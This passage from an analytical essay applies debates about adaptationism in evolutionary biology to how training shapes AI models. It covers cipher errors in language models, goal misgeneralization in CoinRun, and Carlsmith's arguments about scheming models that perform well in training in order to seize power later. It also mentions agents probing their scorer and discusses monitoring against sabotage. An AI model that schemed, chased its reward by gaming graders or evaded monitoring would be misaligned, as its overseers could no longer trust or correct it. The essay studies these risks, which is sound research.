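Even so, people who rank traits by harm won't all rank them the same way, so whoever decides which traits to measure is partly deciding whose losses count. A company selling a coding assistant cares most about programming skill, and perhaps about how often the assistant deletes customers' files. A parent may care more about what a chatbot tells a lonely teenager, and a public health official about whether it can explain how to culture a dangerous virus.

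A bigger problem for the explanatory adaptationist is that unselected traits can do harm too. Dawkins could treat neutral changes as a boring part of evolution because nobody thought they built the eye. But people choke to death because food and air share a passage in the throat. Constraint and ancestry help to explain that arrangement, and it would be strange to call it boring. In AI, a byproduct of training can do harm, as when fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also makes it hostile in unrelated conversations.

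Yudkowsky and Soares reverse Dawkins's ranking. They think selection explains why a superintelligent AI would be capable, but they most fear the goals that selection left undetermined. A strange preference that would be a curiosity in a weak system could be disastrous in a powerful one. The explanatory claim can therefore be true of competence without being a reason to neglect the traits that arose by accident.

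Selected traits can also be harmful in ways nobody intended. Davis's pessimist mentions breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbors lay fewer. Because bullying helped a hen lay more eggs than her neighbors, the breeders had unknowingly selected for aggression, rather than getting it as a byproduct in Sober's sense.

### A poor guide to research

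Agreeing that competence matters most may not show someone how to study it. Downes makes this complaint about Evolutionary Psychology, a school whose name he capitalizes to distinguish it from the wider study of behavior and evolution. Its leading figures, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, describe the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. One proposed program makes men prefer women whose waists measure about 0.7 times their hips, supposedly because this ratio is a sign of fertility.

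Researchers in this school identify adaptations by looking for evidence of design. Downes classifies them as explanatory adaptationists and argues that they miss much of what selection does. Selection can shape the number of eggs in a nest or the age at which an animal matures, but someone searching only for traits as elaborate as an eye would overlook both. In one experiment, biologists moved guppies from a stream where predators ate adults to one where the predator ate juveniles. Within 11 years, or 30 to 60 generations, the guppies were maturing later and growing larger, as theory had predicted.

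Reward could shape many ordinary traits in a language model, such as how long it keeps trying before it gives up, how often it asks for clarification, or how sure it has to be before it states something as fact. Researchers who look only for hidden goals or sophisticated plans could overlook these traits, even though an agent that never gives up may do more damage than one with a slightly odd goal.

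Downes thinks explanatory adaptationism mainly serves to separate biology from natural theology, the attempt to prove God's existence from nature, and does little to help biologists find new hypotheses. An explanatory adaptationist could reply that the view was never meant to be a research method. Downes's argument doesn't show that anything other than selection produces apparent design.

Selection theorems are an attempt to derive such a method from the explanatory claim, and they are open to a version of his objection. If researchers start from an ideal agent with a single clear goal, they may find theorems about that agent but learn little about systems that are competent in other ways. DragonGod proposes starting instead from the optimization process and asking what it produces, whether or not the result is an agent. The theory could then apply to language models again, though theorems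 covering so many kinds of system may say less about each one.

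## The view that selection is a useful research assumption

Methodological adaptationism is the policy of starting work on any trait by asking what it was selected for. A researcher can follow it while doubting that selection predicts most traits and having no opinion about which traits matter most. The main test of the policy is whether people who follow it learn more than they would by starting with a different question.

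### The record in physiology

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defended the policy in 1983 in reply to Gould and Lewontin. He thought physiology had advanced for centuries because people kept asking what organs were for. William Harvey asked why veins have valves. Seeing that they let blood flow only towards the heart helped him work out that blood circulates. Mayr also cited the thymus, which many doctors thought more or less useless as late as the 1950s. It turned out to be where an important class of immune cells matures.

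Mayr also proposed that biologists should first try to explain a trait by selection, and attribute it to chance only after those attempts have failed. He reasoned that a specific function can be tested, but nobody can prove that a trait has no function.

Another argument for the method is that a shortfall from the calculated optimum can point to constraints. For example, the biologist Geoffrey Parker calculated how long a male dung fly should mate before leaving to find another female. A male who stays longer fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, so there is a best time to leave. Parker calculated a best time of about 41 minutes, but real flies took about 36. Without the calculation, nobody would have had a reason to ask why the flies leave about five minutes early. The difference might be due to a cost that the model left out or a limit on what the flies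 can sense.

The gap is informative only if the calculation is right. If Parker had misjudged how quickly males find new females, the gap would come from an error in his model. A biologist can also keep adding drawbacks of a behavior to the model until the gap closes. Gould and Lewontin complained about this habit.

### Is the record a good enough reason?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher demanded a justification for the method that does not depend on the empirical claim. If researchers look for adaptations first because they believe most traits are adaptations, the method is only as reliable as that belief, and someone who calls it "just a method" is still relying on an assumption about nature.

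Mayr appeals to physiology to meet this demand, but the appeal supports less than he wanted. Physiologists study hearts, glands and veins, which are among the best candidates for adaptation, so their success is weak evidence that the method will work on the shape of a chin. Harvey, who lived more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, asked what the valves do and could answer without knowing how they arose. The record therefore gives more support to asking what a part does now than to asking what it was selected for.

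Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology, thinks that asking "What is this trait for?" causes trouble because the expected answer is a function. A researcher who correctly says the trait is a byproduct seems not to have answered. Lloyd prefers to ask what factors account for the trait. Adaptation, byproduct, drift and ancestry are then all proper answers, and each needs its own evidence.

Lloyd's main example is the female orgasm, for which biologists have proposed about twenty adaptive explanations. In 1979 the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed instead that it is a byproduct. On his account, selection favored orgasm in men, and women can have orgasms because both sexes develop from the same embryonic tissues. Facts about embryos are good evidence for deciding between Symons's account and the adaptive ones, but they don't help anyone choose between two adaptive explanations, so a researcher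 who asks only what function orgasm serves has no reason to consider them. Lloyd also objects to treating the byproduct account as a null hypothesis, accepted by default when other explanations fail, because it makes causal claims that evidence can count for or against. For example, Zietsch and Santtila found no direct relationship between women's orgasm rates and how many children they had, which is hard to reconcile with many adaptive accounts, but their earlier genetic analysis counted against the byproduct account.

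To illustrate her worry, suppose a trait has no function, and each test of a proposed function has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. A researcher who follows Mayr's rule and tests up to twenty independent proposals before giving up has a 64 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the trait has a function.

A defender of the method can answer that "what factors account for it?" is too vague to suggest an experiment, while a biologist who proposes a function knows what to measure. That seems right, and it is a reason for some people in a field to ask about functions while others study development or ancestry. But it doesn't justify Mayr's rule that nobody may propose a byproduct until adaptationists have no more functions to suggest.

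### Predicting errors from next-word prediction

The method's best success in AI is *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), in which McCoy, Yao and colleagues study language models by first working out what problem training required the models to solve. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. They compare it to adaptationist explanation in biology, citing Godfrey-Smith, and cite Gould and Lewontin as a warning that such explanations can mislead.

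Most of a language model's training is pretraining on internet text, and a network that predicts words well has to be sensitive to how probable strings of words are. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would stay sensitive to probability even in tasks where it should make no difference, such as decoding a cipher that has only one right answer.

They derived this from Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given the coded text, is proportional to

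P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first term measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second measures how common the answer is in ordinary text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would not matter. But if the model is slightly unsure of the cipher, the first term is above zero for some wrong answers, and ordinary phrases then have an advantage. Suppose a coded sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl". The model's decoding favors "owl" over "own" by 9 to 1, but "own" is a thousand times more common in that position. Together, these give odds of about 111 to 1 in favor of "own". The numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so.

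"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The main cipher test started with 100 sentences from a news site. The researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length to make a less probable set, then shuffled the words of that set to make a very improbable one. They encoded all three sets by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so the same simple rule decodes every sentence, whether or not it makes sense.

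They also compared common tasks with rare ones of similar difficulty. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the internet, because 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13 to hide spoilers.

| Task | Case predicted to be easier | GPT-4 accuracy | Case predicted to be harder | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentences | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
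| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is shuffled words | 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The most striking result is GPT-4's score of 2 percent on a shift of 2, compared with 82 percent on a shift of 1 and 76 percent on a shift of 3. Anyone who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 by counting letters could also undo a shift of 2.

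The method also predicted where performance should not differ. Internet text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 percent of the time in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order. This makes it less likely that models are simply worse at any kind of backward sorting.

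Some of the wrong answers also fit the explanation. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling, both models restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the unlikely one, which was the correct answer. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and it sometimes produced an unrelated famous quotation instead, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

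In Sober's terms, these errors are byproducts. Training favored sensitivity to probability because it improves prediction, and that sensitivity also causes mistakes with ciphers. So a researcher who starts by asking what training favored can discover a trait that it did not favor. Lloyd's complaint is about people who accept only a function as the answer, so it doesn't apply to McCoy and colleagues, who were looking for malfunctions.

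Unexpectedly, GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the internet text they checked. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents, with fewer message boards and more articles explaining ciphers. Like Parker, they try to learn from a gap between prediction and result, and their approach has the same weakness as his. OpenAI has not published the training text, so the explanation could be true or a way to rescue the theory.

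The effect of task frequency does little to show that the assumption about selection is useful, since most people would expect a system to do better at what it has practiced. The effect of improbable answers is better evidence. McCoy and colleagues found it by asking what next-word prediction would reward in a network that was unsure of the answer. They point out that an ordinary test of cipher skills would miss the effect because it would use ordinary sentences.

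The case is also favorable because the training task is simple, takes up most of training, and has a mathematical description. It is much harder to say exactly what a company rewarded when it trained a model with thousands of tasks and several kinds of grader.

### Later models

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, so models can improve on the hard cases without refuting this claim. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its decoding, but the same shifts remained easiest. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same kinds of sensitivity.

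The o1 model was a more interesting test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, reports results for the preview version on some of the same tasks. On the cipher, its accuracy was 92 percent for the most probable answers and 47 percent for the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. On this task, reasoning training improved accuracy without making the model less sensitive to the answer's probability.

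The effect of task rarity shrank much more. In the first tests, o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of each task, often close to perfect on both. McCoy and colleagues then made the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted alphabetically much better than in reverse. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12, though only when the answers were not very probable.

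They also found the effect in the length of o1's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI reported as a count of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded the difference was gone.

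These results are less impressive as predictions than the original ones. McCoy and colleagues wrote that training for reasoning might remove the sensitivity and that earlier training on text might preserve it, so almost any result would have fitted. They conclude that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimization applied to a system. That is good advice, but the method will make risky predictions again only if researchers specify in advance how strong each kind will be.

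Nobody seems to have repeated the whole set of tests on the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, so later evidence comes from related work. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes giving enciphered text to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model decoded the text correctly after very long reasoning, which included repeated doubts about the answer because the output "does not make sense in English". It also failed to encode a text with a Caesar shift of 3, although its intermediate steps were right. These trials were informal, but the doubts fit a suggestion in the o1 study that reasoning models may evaluate candidate answers partly by how plausible they sound.

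A cleaner design would use random letters, so that the model has no English to recover. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) does this by asking Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 which shift produced a string of random letters. Every shift is equally likely, so any steady preference for one must come from the model.

Results on grammar are more mixed. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences as the words in them become rarer. For one type of passive sentence, the average accuracy of seven models fell from 80 percent with the most common words to 66 percent with the rarest. For sentences about causing something to happen, average accuracy stayed at 74 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to each sentence, but fell from 93 to 84 percent when they asked a similar group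 of models yes-or-no questions. So whether rare words are harder depends on the construction and on how the models are tested. *FreqBLiMP* warns against reading the drops as a simple loss of grammatical knowledge.

*Adam's Law* (2026) makes the broader claim that models perform better when a prompt uses more common wording. It proves, under stated assumptions, that common paraphrases have lower loss, but it presents the step from lower loss to better performance as a hypothesis supported by experiments. Any argument from what training favored to what a model will do requires a similar step, which only experiments can test.

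### Why a model's history matters

McCoy and colleagues used facts about how developers train models to predict what finished models would do. Many researchers instead find some structure inside a finished model and propose a purpose for it. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticizes this practice in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She thinks a researcher who ignores how a structure arose will find it hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

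A structure in a trained model may have been useful early in training and then lost its use, as the human tailbone did. It may be a side effect that never had a use. Or it may have been a necessary step towards something else, and a researcher who finds that the finished model works without it will wrongly call it unimportant. Saphra accepts that some claims don't require studying how the model developed in training, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain kind of word.

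Her case study concerns BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Its attention heads are components that control how much the model draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. In "the cook burned the thick soup", one head may link "burned" to "soup", and another may link "soup" to "thick". Some heads specialize in grammatical links like these, although nobody programs them to. A natural assumption is that these heads exist because they help the model with grammar.

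The evidence from finished models was mixed. Removing the specialized heads damaged performance more than removing other heads. But the rest of the network might have come to depend on them without using them for grammar, much as removing an old pipe can damage a wall built around it. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* reports that the strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability across 25 separately trained models.

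In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, trained BERT three times from different random starting points and watched the pattern appear each time. It strengthened abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, as the loss fell steeply, and the model's grammar scores jumped soon afterwards.

The order of events suggests a cause but doesn't prove one, so they tested for one by adding a term to the loss that depended on how much of each word's attention went to its grammatical neighbors. The term penalized this pattern when its sign was positive and rewarded it when its sign was negative. The table gives average results after 100,000 steps.

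| Training | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar score | Score on general language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Models that could not form the pattern never made the later jump in grammar, and encouraging the pattern made the jump come earlier. Tests on a finished model could not have shown this, because they show only whether the model needs the heads now, not whether it needed them to learn.

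When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the loss began to drop sooner, at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model was learning another useful strategy that the pattern normally crowds out. Suppressing the pattern briefly produced slightly better models than ordinary training did, though this advantage faded with longer training. If the suppression continued after the model had learned the other strategy, the pattern never appeared suddenly as it usually does, even when the researchers removed the penalty.

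Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. That seems too strong, because the suppressed models still scored 0.67 on a test of choosing the acceptable sentence from two, where guessing scores 0.5. The penalty may also have done more than remove specialized heads. It discouraged attention to the words that matter most for grammar, which would probably hurt a model however it was organized. The experiment does show that the pattern, or the information it carries, helps BERT learn grammar.

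An adaptationist's first guess about these heads was therefore roughly right, but it would have been wrong to believe that training had settled on the best amount of the pattern. Saphra describes a clearer failure of adaptationism in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, although one could easily assume that the network needs them.

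Her own parable from biology supports adaptationism more than she might like. The prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. Early naturalists thought the markings were camouflage. Charles Swynnerton suggested that they work as signatures, which let a bird recognize its own eggs and reject those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Later evidence supported him. When birds that cuckoos exploit spread to islands without such parasites, their eggs gradually lose their elaborate markings. The early naturalists' mistake was to stop at their first adaptive explanation without testing it, but the correct explanation was also adaptive, as Mayr would have advised biologists to expect.

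Saphra doesn't reject explanations that appeal to training. She told Quanta that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Her position is close to Lloyd's, since a record of training can show whether a structure is useful, left over or accidental. The main obstacle is access to such records, because companies rarely release versions of a model from the middle of training, and outsiders even more rarely see several runs of a large model.

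### Hypothesis, default or precaution

Someone who says "assume the model was selected for X" may be suggesting a hypothesis to test, setting a default that others have to disprove, or recommending a precaution against a serious mistake. These three uses need different justifications, but alignment researchers seldom say which one they mean.

A hypothesis needs very little evidence to be worth testing, because if it fails, the researcher has only lost some time. Mayr's kind of evidence, a record of useful discoveries, is enough to justify the test. McCoy and colleagues call their approach a "source of hypotheses", and they tested the ones it gave them.

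Treating a hypothesis as probable because the method suggested it is a mistake. Imagّine researchers test 100 traits to see whether reward produced them, and the test is positive for 90 percent of the traits that reward produced and 20 percent of the others. If reward produced 30 of the traits, the researchers can expect 41 positive results, of which 27, or 66 percent, are correct. If reward produced only 5, they can expect 23.5 positive results, of which only 19 percent are correct. The question and the test are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the share of traits that reward produced, and a belief about that share is a version of the empirical claim.

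In AI safety, it is easy to miss the shift from using selection as a research assumption to treating it as a finding. A researcher asks what reward would favor, thinks of a model that chases its score, and finds that this could explain several odd transcripts. Asking that question would have been a good way to decide what to look for before METR reported that OpenAI's agents were investigating their scorer. But we can't infer from one real case what fraction of models chase their score, or what fraction of odd transcripts this explains. To estimate either, the researcher has to count the cases where the idea failed and compare the idea with rival explanations.

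A default puts a greater burden on other people. If reward-seeking is the default explanation for a model's behavior, anyone who thinks the behavior came from pretraining has to prove it, and until they do, everyone else assumes that reward was responsible. Mayr's rule is a default in this sense. Kitcher's demand is a strong objection here, because a default decides what people believe when the evidence is poor, and in AI the evidence is often poor. The best reason for a default would be that it is usually right, but that is the empirical claim again. A field might also adopt a default for convenience, as courts do when they have to reach a verdict, but then nobody should cite a conclusion that rests on the default as a discovery.

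A company can justify a precaution without assuming any kind of adaptationism. Suppose monitoring a model costs a company 1 unit, an undetected act of sabotage would cost 100,000, and monitoring would prevent half of such acts. Monitoring is worth its cost if the chance of sabotage is above 1 in 50,000. The calculation is the same whether a harmful goal would come from reward, from stories in the pretraining text or from an accident of sampling. A company can therefore monitor a model that it thinks is very probably harmless, and its decision to do so is not evidence that training favors sabotage.

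The company needs some reason to think the chance is above the threshold, and the threshold is higher for more expensive precautions. If canceling the model costs 20,000 and prevents every act of sabotage, the chance has to be above 1 in 5. Some precautions also depend on what causes the sabotage. Monitoring can catch sabotage whatever its cause, but a company that changes its reward to prevent sabotage is relying on reward to shape the trait, and it needs evidence that reward does so.

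## Arguments in which rival motives earn the same reward

A company can use reward to train away a bad motive only if the motive lowers the model's reward. Two models may give the same answers in training for different reasons, and graders who see only the answers will score them equally. The reward advantage is then zero, so in the formula for training with a penalty, the factor from reward is exp(0) = 1, and the final odds between the two motives equal the starting odds.

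A tie in reward affects the three kinds of adaptationism differently. Someone who predicts motives from reward alone cannot predict which motive training will produce. Explanatory adaptationism is unaffected, because selection can still explain the skill that models with either motive share. The answer to the methodological question "what was it selected for?" fits both motives equally well, so a researcher has to ask something else to distinguish them.

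### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created a tie of this kind in CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent with the coin in a random spot that it could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to new surroundings but it appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward.

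A raw score can hide the failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time. A baseline agent, used to measure how often an agent would hit the coin in passing, got it 55.50 percent of the time. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters.

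On the training levels, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to go right make the same moves and earn the same reward. In Sober's terms, there was selection for moving right, because that was how an agent reached the coin, but no selection for either motive over the other. To use Novick's kind of contrast, reward explains why the agent runs to the end rather than wandering about, but not why it heads right rather than towards the coin.

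Langosco and colleagues attribute the result to inductive bias. "Move right" seems to be easier for this kind of network to learn than "move to the coin". They also found that two parts of the agent, trained on the same rewards, had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chooses moves, and the critic predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, moving away from the position that the critic rated highest.

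In another test, an agent earned reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so pursuing the color and pursuing the shape were rewarded equally. Later, given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

Inductive bias can also determine which motive an agent learns when rival motives earn nearly, but not exactly, the same reward. In one game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

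But a small difference in reward can be enough to break a tie. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place on just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it. If an agent that ignores the coin hits 55 percent of moved coins by accident, seeking the coin could have earned extra coins on at most 0.9 percent of levels (45 percent of 2 percent). Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

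*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts game levels by whether they distinguish the true goal from a substitute. In two of its games, agents trained by every method tested scored well on the levels that do not, so a high score there was no evidence of which goal an agent was pursuing. To separate two goals, developers have to know what both are and build a situation in which they lead to different behavior.

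### Four models with the same score

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether ordinary training methods will produce schemers, meaning models that do well in training so that they can later gain power for themselves or other AI systems. He roughly estimates a 25 percent chance that a model would be scheming if it were somewhat more capable than people, had coherent goals and understood how developers were training it.

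Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that might earn close to the maximum:

- A "training saint" wants gold coins in this episode, just as the developers intended.
- A model with a misgeneralized goal wants gold objects, and the only gold objects in training are coins.
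- A reward seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something that extends beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time, and expects that scoring well now will help it get them.

Cotra argues that misleading raters earns a model more reward. Even if she is right, her argument doesn't show whether training favors a reward seeker or a schemer, because both would act to get high ratings and so earn the same reward.

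Carlsmith divides the arguments about scheming into those that compare finished models and those that depend on the path training takes to reach them. The best known of the first kind is the counting argument:

1. To earn high reward, each kind of non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because paperclips, staples or happiness over all time would each give it a reason to do well in training.
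3. So there are more possible schemers with high reward than non-schemers with high reward.
4. Other things being equal, gradient descent will therefore select a schemer.

Carlsmith has doubts about the second step, which assumes that doing well in training would serve such a model's goal. Training might keep changing the model's goals even while the model performs perfectly. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. He might end up passionate about bricks, or at least favoring different charities.

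The last step is weaker still, because it assumes that gradient descent is equally likely to select each individual model, and nothing in the first three steps supports that. Carlsmith compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner by counting nearby restaurants. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but the count is a poor guide if Bob prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith therefore relies more on a "hazy" version, in which he claims only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is unprincipled.

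He also warns that counting arguments tend to leave out how powerful selection is. Nearly all arrangements of car parts fail to make a car, yet factories build cars. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 steps of gradient descent could overcome those odds if each step halved the remaining possibilities. That is correct if something in training favors the non-schemers, but more steps make no difference if the two kinds of model are exactly tied in reward and in every other respect that affects training.

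### Simple goals and extra reasoning

The simplicity argument is meant to explain why training would favor schemers. Many goals can motivate scheming, so the simplest of them is probably simpler than the particular goal a non-schemer needs. If gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, it will tend to find that simpler goal.

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals but thinks the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters (weights) uses 1 percent of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand what its developers want, so it must store those concepts too. The only saving is in specifying which stored concept to use as a goal, and a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of 2^50 concepts.

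A schemer, however, has to do some reasoning that the other models can skip, such as working out that a good score serves its long-term goal. If that takes 10 of the 10,000 steps that a large network can perform in sequence, it uses 0.1 percent of the available computation. As a share, that looks a thousand times larger than the saving of a millionth of the parameters. The comparison is crude, since nobody knows how many parameters are worth one step of computation, and Carlsmith thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter amid the noise of a real training run.

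Strong versions of the simplicity argument also have odd implications. If training searched for the simplest long-term goal, and that goal were "maximize hydrogen", then a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, and the CoinRun agent gives some reason to agree with him, because the wrong goal it learned was still closely related to what it did in training.

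### Where the arguments claim a reward advantage

Carlsmith separates two ways simplicity can enter these arguments. A simpler goal might leave more parameters free for other work, so the model scores higher. Schemers then have a reward advantage, and the argument is about selection. Or gradient descent might tend towards simple solutions even when they score no higher. The rewards are then tied, and "gradient descent favors schemers" is a claim about inductive bias.

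The arguments about the path of training also differ on this point. In the more traditional story, a model picks up by chance a long-term goal that goes along with good performance, later comes to understand its training, and from then on performs well to advance that goal. Schemers don't have to score higher than other models for this to happen, but the goal has to survive until the model understands its situation. Before then, reward works against the goal whenever pursuing it lowers the model's score.

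The other story starts with a model whose goal matches the reward imperfectly. Once the model understands its training, a long-term goal would motivate it to score as well as it can, so turning it into a schemer would raise its reward. Correcting its goal to the one the developers intended would raise the reward just as much, so scheming has a reward advantage only over the model's present goal. Which change gradient descent makes then depends on which is "nearest", and Carlsmith sees considerations on both sides. Schemer-like goals may be so common that one is usually close by, but earlier training has already pushed the model towards what the developers reward.

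Reachability, which Hubinger and colleagues saw as a possible obstacle to learned search, is a problem here too. A model that cares about coins only in this episode might earn no extra reward for caring about them slightly longer, so training may not gradually turn it into one that cares about them forever.

| Argument | Favors | Does it claim a difference in reward? |
|---|---|---|
| More goals lead to scheming | Schemers | No |
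| Training tends towards simple goals | Schemers | No |
| Simple goals free parameters for other work | Schemers | Yes |
| A long-term goal arises by chance and survives | Schemers | No, but reward must not remove the goal first |
| Scheming is the nearest way to raise the score | Schemers | Yes over the present goal, no over other high-scoring goals |
| Schemers need extra reasoning | Non-schemers | Yes, if the reasoning takes resources from the task |

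Only two arguments for schemers claim a clear reward advantage. One relies on a saving that Carlsmith thinks is tiny, and the other relies on a path that gradient descent may not be able to follow. Most of the case for schemers therefore depends on what training does when rival motives earn the same reward.

### Does counting prove too much?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that generalizes has to give the right answers on new data, while one that only memorizes its training data can give any answers there. There are therefore more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by the same reasoning gradient descent should produce networks that memorize, but it regularly produces networks that generalize.

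Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 different tables of answers. About 10^430,096,561 of them fit the 992 problems used in training, and almost none of these get even half of the other sums right. Yet networks trained on those problems generalize to new ones.

Networks can memorize their training data without generalizing. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalized well. Ordinary gradient descent avoided these bad solutions and reached one with 98.5 percent accuracy on new data.

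They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome that we have no reason to favor. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we counted every angle at which a die could come to rest, instead of its six faces, we would expect it to balance on an edge or corner most of the time, which it almost never does. They think the hazy argument makes the same mistake, since we could also say that there are "lots of ways" for a network to memorize its training data.

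They also doubt that a model has a goal in the sense the counting argument requires. The argument assumes a model has a slot for a goal, which could hold paperclips as easily as honesty. On their view, a model learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is a summary people use to describe the resulting behavior, so there is no list of goals to count.

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but stressed, in comments on a draft, that he relies on the hazy version. Some readers who worry about scheming agreed that the strict version is very weak. Others objected that networks generalize well today because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent memorization, and that nobody has yet put the same work into preventing scheming.

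Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on networks that search, replied that the parody does not apply to his argument because he doesn't count every function equally. As Carlsmith describes Hubinger's view, a model's chance of selection depends on its simplicity. A rule for addition is much shorter than a table of 100 million arbitrary sums, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. Weighting functions by simplicity answers the parody, but it turns the counting argument into the simplicity argument, which needs evidence that schemers are simpler in whatever sense matters to gradient descent.

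The hazy argument also holds up better than Belrose and Pope allow. It supports giving a possibility substantial weight only if we have no reason to think otherwise. We now have an excellent reason to doubt that networks merely memorize their training data, because they have done well on new data in many tests. Good scores on new tasks don't provide the same reassurance about scheming, since schemers and non-schemers could both earn them.

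### Counting weights instead of functions

Both sides of this dispute need to know how common different functions are among possible networks, and researchers can measure that for small ones. For example, a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign outputs to the four possible inputs. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b at random between −1 and 1, the neuron always outputs 0 in 27 percent of cases and always outputs 1 in another 27 percent. In 2 percent of cases, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. No choice of w₁, w₂ and b makes it output 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

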